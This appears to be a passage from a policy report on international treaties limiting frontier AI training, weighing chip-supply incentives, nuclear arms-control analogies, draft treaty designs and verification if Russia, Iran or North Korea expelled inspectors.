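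A Security Council resolution of December 2017 bans the supply of machinery and electrical equipment to North Korea, including computers and chips. Offering it AI hardware would therefore require an exemption or a new resolution, as well as American consent.

Offering chips can secure commitments, at least from friendly governments. In November 2025 the United States approved sales of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips to each of two companies, one in the United Arab Emirates and one in Saudi Arabia, on condition that the companies met security and reporting requirements.

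Making the same offer to Russia could create the danger it is meant to prevent. A shipment of 35,000 GB300s has the computing power of roughly 80,000 H100s, about nine times that of the alleged Indian shipments. With it, Russia could reach 10^27 operations in about a year instead of nine. If Russia then expelled the inspectors, it would keep the chips. Sending fuel oil to North Korea carried less of this risk, because each delivery ran out and the next could be withheld.

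Suppliers could keep the chips abroad and sell access over the internet, which they could cut off after a violation. Russia seems unlikely to find this attractive. Putin said in November 2025 that "we cannot allow critical dependence on foreign systems", and a year later that Russia must not end up cut off from AI technology, according to the newspaper Vedomosti. He objects to the same dependence that makes cloud access safe for suppliers to offer. Russia could rely on open-weight models indefinitely, but nobody could withdraw them after a violation.

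Another compromise would be to supply chips better suited to running models than to training them. *Russia's Sberbank wants Chinese chips for its GigaChat AI*, from Tom's Hardware, describes a Huawei chip of this kind, with a separate version for training. The distinction is weakening, though, because developers now improve models partly by having them attempt huge numbers of problems, and most of that work consists of running the model.

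Security assurances could be offered without adding to a state's computing power. In October 2026 Ukrainian drones struck Yandex and Sber data centres with about 11 per cent of Russia's data-centre capacity, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia’s AI Ambitions Take a Hit With Ukrainian Data Center Strikes* (2026). Yandex permanently lost about 3 per cent of the affected cloud-customer data. A promise not to attack declared data centres might therefore appeal to Moscow, and to Tehran, and would give both a reason to declare their sites. But Ukraine would have to make the promise to Russia, and it is very unlikely to do so during the war while Russian companies develop AI for weapons.

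### What the three governments have said about limits

Putin said on 26 November 2026 that Russia must itself control the safety of its AI models, according to RIA Novosti, and proposed extending the national AI strategy to 2036, according to Izvestia. Russia does accept regulation by its own state, and Atlantic Council's *Russia wants to sell ‘sovereign AI’ abroad. Here’s what it’s really selling* (2026) describes a new law that puts domestic models under state control. Putin's statements neither accept nor reject an international cap on training, but they are hard to reconcile with letting foreign inspectors check Russian models. Russia's record on military AI is clearer. Besides its resistance in Geneva, it voted in December 2024 against a non-binding UN resolution affirming that international law applies to military AI.

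Iran abstained on that resolution, which 159 states supported. Its membership of the World AI Cooperation Organization is little evidence either way. We have not examined Iranian official documents on advanced AI, so we don't know whether Iran has taken a position on a binding cap.

North Korea was the only state to join Russia in voting against the resolution. The same month it voted, with Russia and Belarus, against a resolution calling for talks on autonomous weapons. North Korea's official statements on limits to advanced AI are likewise not examined here. In September 2025, after watching a test of attack drones, Kim Jong Un said that rapidly developing AI for such drones was a top priority. He would probably agree to forgo large training runs, which he cannot carry out, more readily than AI in his weapons.

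## Arguments by analogy: treaty designs drawn from the nuclear record

Russia, Iran and North Korea have never negotiated a limit on AI development, so people who design such agreements argue mostly by analogy with older treaties, especially nuclear ones. Whether the comparison helps depends on which lesson they draw from those treaties.

### What people take from older treaties

Baker, who draws the most hopeful lesson, compared how governments verified three groups of nuclear agreements: nonproliferation agreements, limits on American and Russian forces, and test bans. In each group, the strongest widely adopted verification system has had no known major failure. Earlier, weaker systems failed, most seriously in Iraq, which came close to building a bomb while under inspection.

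All the strong verification systems grew out of weak ones. Inspectors started with research reactors and later covered all of a state's nuclear plants, and the superpowers let each other inspect intermediate-range missiles before long-range ones. Baker therefore advises governments to start early with a limited system for checking AI chips, with powers they can widen later, and to develop inspection methods that protect secrets.

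This record is better evidence about detection than about durability. It cannot include violations that nobody found, and a government turning inspectors away doesn't count as a failure in it. Iran ended its extra inspections in 2021, and Russia closed its bases to American inspectors in 2022. Both countries were under systems that Baker ranks among the strongest.

*Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) examines the IAEA, the START treaties, the chemical and biological weapons conventions, and the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states that coordinate their export controls. The Wassenaar Arrangement is the closest precedent for a supply control. Russia is a member, decisions require consensus, and there is no procedure for expelling members. Russia has used its position to obstruct updates to the lists of controlled goods, so other members have adopted controls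 outside the arrangement. Chip suppliers would be unwise to give a veto to a state whose supplies they might need to cut off.

The same study shows how one event can support different lessons. In 2001 the United States rejected a plan to verify compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention. Wasil and colleagues cite this as evidence that governments fear losing commercial secrets, but they also quote the American ambassador's complaint that cheats could still have hidden their work. Someone designing AI inspections would make them less intrusive to address the first concern and more intrusive to address the second.

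Daley calls the nuclear analogy "methodological, not strategic". Arms control scholars have good methods for working out what inspectors can see, what secrets they might learn and how much doubt a government will tolerate. But some nuclear agreements rested partly on each side accepting that the other could destroy it. If the first country to build a sufficiently advanced AI would gain a lasting advantage, the country in the lead would have much less reason to accept a limit.

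Daley's main historical example is the test ban talks of early 1963. Seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so the United States wanted seven on-site inspections a year. The Soviet Union offered three. Both numbers were political rather than scientific judgements about how much doubt was acceptable. The two governments never agreed on a number, and the treaty they signed that year left out underground tests.

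Daley expects similar disputes over AI to be self-reinforcing. A state that fears spying restricts what inspectors may see, which leaves more doubt about its compliance. Opponents of the agreement then demand more access, which makes the state more afraid of spying. To slow this cycle, Daley suggests that experts from both sides test monitoring methods together before governments settle their positions. An international group of scientists did this for the nuclear test ban, but the work took two decades.

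### Objections and replies

Many critics think AI is too different from nuclear weapons for the comparison to be useful. They point out that AI has uses throughout the economy, that private companies develop most of it, that it changes quickly and that nobody agrees on how to measure a violation.

Chemicals, like AI, have enormous civilian value, yet 193 states have joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, which lets inspectors into chemical plants. This is good evidence against the claim that governments will never open a valuable industry to inspection. It is weaker evidence against the objection that limits cost too much, because the convention bans weapons but allows useful chemistry, whereas a limit on AI development would ban the most capable commercial models.

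Private ownership seems a smaller obstacle. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a 2025 draft treaty, notes that American regulators keep two resident inspectors at every commercial nuclear power plant. The Russian state already owns Sber, one of the country's two main AI developers.

Rapid change is a more serious problem. The physics of enriching uranium has not changed since 1970, but the computing power needed for a given AI capability keeps falling. The draft treaty would let the head of its technical body change the cap immediately in urgent cases, although the change would lapse after 30 days unless the United States and China approved it. That is fast enough, but Russia could join under one cap and later have to follow a lower one that two other governments had approved.

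Most drafters measure violations by the amount of computing used because, as Fujimoto and Benz point out, inspectors have no accepted test for a dangerous model. The 2025 draft presumes that anyone who trains above its limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence, so inspectors would not have to prove intent. Daley accepts computing as a measure for now but expects it to become less reliable, partly because developers can make a model more capable by letting it reason for longer, without training it again.

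Hatz replies more generally that a comparison can be useful without being close. It can supply concepts, warn against mistakes and make ambitious proposals thinkable. One warning in Hatz's review comes from the Baruch Plan, the American proposal of 1946 to put dangerous nuclear work under international control. The Soviet Union rejected it, on one reading because Moscow saw it as an attempt to make America's lead permanent. Russia could easily say the same of an AI agreement run by Washington and Beijing. But nearly every state eventually joined the NPT, even though it is openly unequal.

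Hatz also reports that nuclear weapons have only one history, and nobody can rerun it with different treaties to see which clauses mattered. This limitation applies to every lesson here.

### What the drafts provide

Three proposals differ widely on how to treat non-members, how members may leave and how to enforce the terms. Miotti (2023), in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, wrote a short treaty modelled partly on the NPT. The 2025 draft is much more detailed and comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that thinks superintelligence built with present methods would probably kill everyone. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, examined how a treaty should end or let members leave, but did not draft one.

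| | Miotti, 2023 | MIRI draft, 2025 | Finke, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First members | Any two states that ratify | United States and China | NATO members and China (assumed) |
| Non-members | No article on them | No chips or chipmaking equipment; force as a last resort | Pressure to join |
| Exit notice | 6 months, with reasons | 12 months, with removal of chips | 4 months |
| Response to violations | Report suspected cases to the UN Security Council | Penalties if the US and China agree; members may also act alone | Mainly loss of reputation (assumed) |

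Miotti's draft would do little about a Russian violation, because Russia can veto any action by the Security Council. Under the MIRI draft, Russia would have no veto, but China would. The draft's executive council, which at first consists only of the United States and China, can order penalties or a surprise inspection only by consensus.

The MIRI draft partly gets around this by letting any member act alone against a project to build superintelligence. The member could use cyberattacks or air strikes if sanctions and other measures failed or there was no time for them, and the council would review the action afterwards. The draft cites the sanctions on Iran, the sabotage of its centrifuges and the strikes of June 2025 as precedents, but concedes that a precedent shows only that something is feasible. The strikes are a discouraging precedent because inspectors have been unable to verify Iran's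 most dangerous uranium since then. Threatening to bomb data centres in Russia or North Korea would also risk nuclear war.

### Designing against past failures

*Notice and the return of benefits.* North Korea claimed in 2003 that it owed only one day's notice, and it kept its nuclear plants when it left the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The MIRI draft tries to prevent a repeat by requiring a departing state to use its 12 months' notice to give up its larger chip clusters and chipmaking equipment, or disable them under supervision. The draft acknowledges that this goes beyond any precedent readily found, and that North Korea accepted sanctions as a consequence of leaving. A state that gave up its chips would still have any models it had already trained.

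Finke's shorter notice period is meant for a different danger, in which an outsider buys enough chips to catch up while the cap still binds members. The fastest that anyone has built a leading data centre so far is about four months, so Finke thinks members should be free to respond within that time. A long notice period restrains a state that wants to cheat openly, but it also delays the states that would have to respond.

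Neither draft treaty has a clause on suspension, although Russia suspended New START without leaving it. Negotiators could treat a 90-day refusal to admit inspectors as notice of withdrawal, which would trigger the duty to return chips. This would stop a government from keeping the benefits of membership while refusing inspections, as Iran has done under the NPT. It might also drive out a state that would otherwise have let inspectors back in.

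Russia's veto ended the UN panel that monitored sanctions on North Korea, and Wasil and colleagues describe how Russian vetoes also protected Syria after it used chemical weapons. An AI agreement could avoid this problem with a snapback like the JCPOA's. Chip exports to a state would stop automatically 30 days after it shut inspectors out, unless every supplier agreed to continue. This rule works best when a state openly refuses inspection, because that can't be mistaken for a technical fault. Daley's suggestion of graduated consequences, beginning with closer inspection, is safer when the evidence is ambiguous.

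No procedure can make a supplier enforce the penalty. Russia and China do not recognise the UN sanctions restored on Iran, and China could ignore a ban on chips for Russia in the same way. China would therefore have to agree to the rule before the first delivery.

Any member can block a decision in the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons, and Russia has used that power. An AI agreement that starts with a few states avoids this problem. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) sketches a path that begins with the United States and China promising not to use AI for purposes such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The two governments would then tell each other about major training runs, test ways of verifying limits and agree on a cap. Other states would join after that.

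The drafters do not expect an agreement between the United States and China to be enough for long. They estimate that if only the United States paused, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both paused, the next closest country would catch up within a couple of years unless they enforced the pause globally. To encourage other countries to join, the drafters would let only members buy AI chips. This might attract Iran, which has few ways of getting chips, more than Russia, which can already buy some through intermediaries and might be able to get them from China. The founders could also attract later members by offering them a real say over the cap, though giving each of them a veto would recreate the problem in Geneva.

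Outsiders can check some treaty limits without inspections. American satellites could still check some of New START's caps after Russia ended inspections. The partial test ban of 1963 needed no inspectors because it covered only tests that other countries could detect from outside, but this left the superpowers free to test underground, which they did for decades.

No satellite could find a cluster as small as the MIRI draft's threshold of 16 H100-equivalents. But the draft also requires operators to switch off a data centre's chips if inspectors cannot establish what the chips are doing, which could make violations easier to see from outside. Thermal images from satellites could probably show whether a large site was still running.

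The Agreed Framework's fuel oil was in one respect a better inducement than its reactors, which were years away. The oil came in stages, so North Korea could see whether each delivery arrived and the suppliers could withhold the next. Iran, by contrast, had to ship out most of its enriched uranium before it got sanctions relief, and it lost much of that relief two years later.

Chips can be supplied in small instalments and become outdated within a few years. Chipmaking equipment could keep producing chips long after a state left the agreement, so the MIRI draft would require American and Chinese agreement for each transfer of equipment but presumes approval for chips sold to members.

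Instalments limit what each side can lose, but they give politicians in the supplier countries a new chance to default every year. *Treaty-Following AI* lists the continued enforcement of early benefit-sharing promises as a hurdle for AI agreements. A partial remedy would be to store the next year's chips in a neutral country, under an agreement that releases them when inspectors confirm compliance. Suppliers would have to pay for the chips in advance, and legislatures would not need to approve each delivery.

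Israel began bombing Iran on the day inspectors had planned to visit its new enrichment site. The MIRI draft could increase Iran's fear of another attack, because it gathers chips into declared sites partly so that other states can disable them more easily. This vulnerability might deter a violation, but it also gives Iran a reason to hide its chips.

A promise not to attack declared data centres would help, especially if it applied only while inspectors had access to them. India and Pakistan signed a similar promise about their nuclear facilities in 1988 and have exchanged lists of those facilities every January since 1992. Iran would need the promise from Israel as well as the United States, and Israel might not be a party to the AI agreement. Even then, Iran might not believe the promise, because it has been attacked twice during negotiations.

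### If inspections stopped in year three

In a hypothetical example, Russia joins a development limit that caps training runs at 10^27 operations. Chip suppliers, which otherwise deny Russia advanced chips, agree to send it 80,000 H100-equivalents in five yearly deliveries of 16,000. Russia already has 10,000, and inspectors watch all of them. At the start of year three, before the third delivery, Russia expels the inspectors over a new round of sanctions but says it will respect the cap.

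The table shows how soon Russia could break that promise if it used all its chips for one training run at 40 per cent of full speed.

| Terms of the agreement | H100-equivalents still working | Time to reach 10^27 |
|---|---|---|
| Suppliers delivered everything in year one | 90,000 | 11 months |
| Suppliers made two yearly deliveries | 42,000 | 23 months |
| Two deliveries, and the new chips lock without a licence | 10,000 | 8 years |

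Under the supply control, the third delivery stops at once and a wider export ban follows after 30 days, both without a vote. If China takes part, Russia has only smuggled chips and those it already owns. Otherwise, Russia may be able to replace some of the missing deliveries, though Chinese factories have few chips to spare.

Under the development limit, Russia's refusal counts as notice of withdrawal after 90 days, and Russia must return the 32,000 chips it received. It would probably refuse to return them, and nobody could safely take them by force. But the other members would no longer have to argue, as they did over New START, about whether Russia was still complying. The rule on switching off data centres would also help, because a large site still running would be a violation that satellites could probably detect.

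The payment schedule and the notice period depend on each other. If suppliers had delivered all the chips in year one, Russia could reach the cap in 11 months, while members that gave 12 months' notice on the day of the expulsion would still be bound by it. With yearly deliveries, those members would be free of the cap almost a year before Russia could reach it. Finke's four-month notice period would leave members time in both cases. These margins would shrink as algorithms improved.

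Licence locks would make the biggest difference, but a government willing to tamper with existing chips might be able to defeat them. The promise not to attack would add little in Russia's case, because its nuclear weapons already deter most attackers and Ukraine would be unlikely to sign. For Iran, the promise could matter more than the chips. Letting it lapse on the day Iran excluded inspectors would be risky, because an attack might follow before anyone could negotiate their return. The same 90 days could serve as a grace period.

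With a cap of 10^24 FLOP, most of these measures would come too late, because Russia's 42,000 H100-equivalents would reach the cap in about 17 hours. Enforcing a cap this low would require chips that stop working almost as soon as inspectors leave.

If the US Congress had blocked the third delivery in this example while Russia was still complying, Russia would have a fair complaint, as Iran did after 2018. One remedy short of expelling the inspectors would be to let Russia keep the chips it had already received, even if it later left the agreement. Somebody would still have to decide which side had defaulted first. The MIRI draft gives that decision to the United States and China, so the United States would be ruling on its own conduct.
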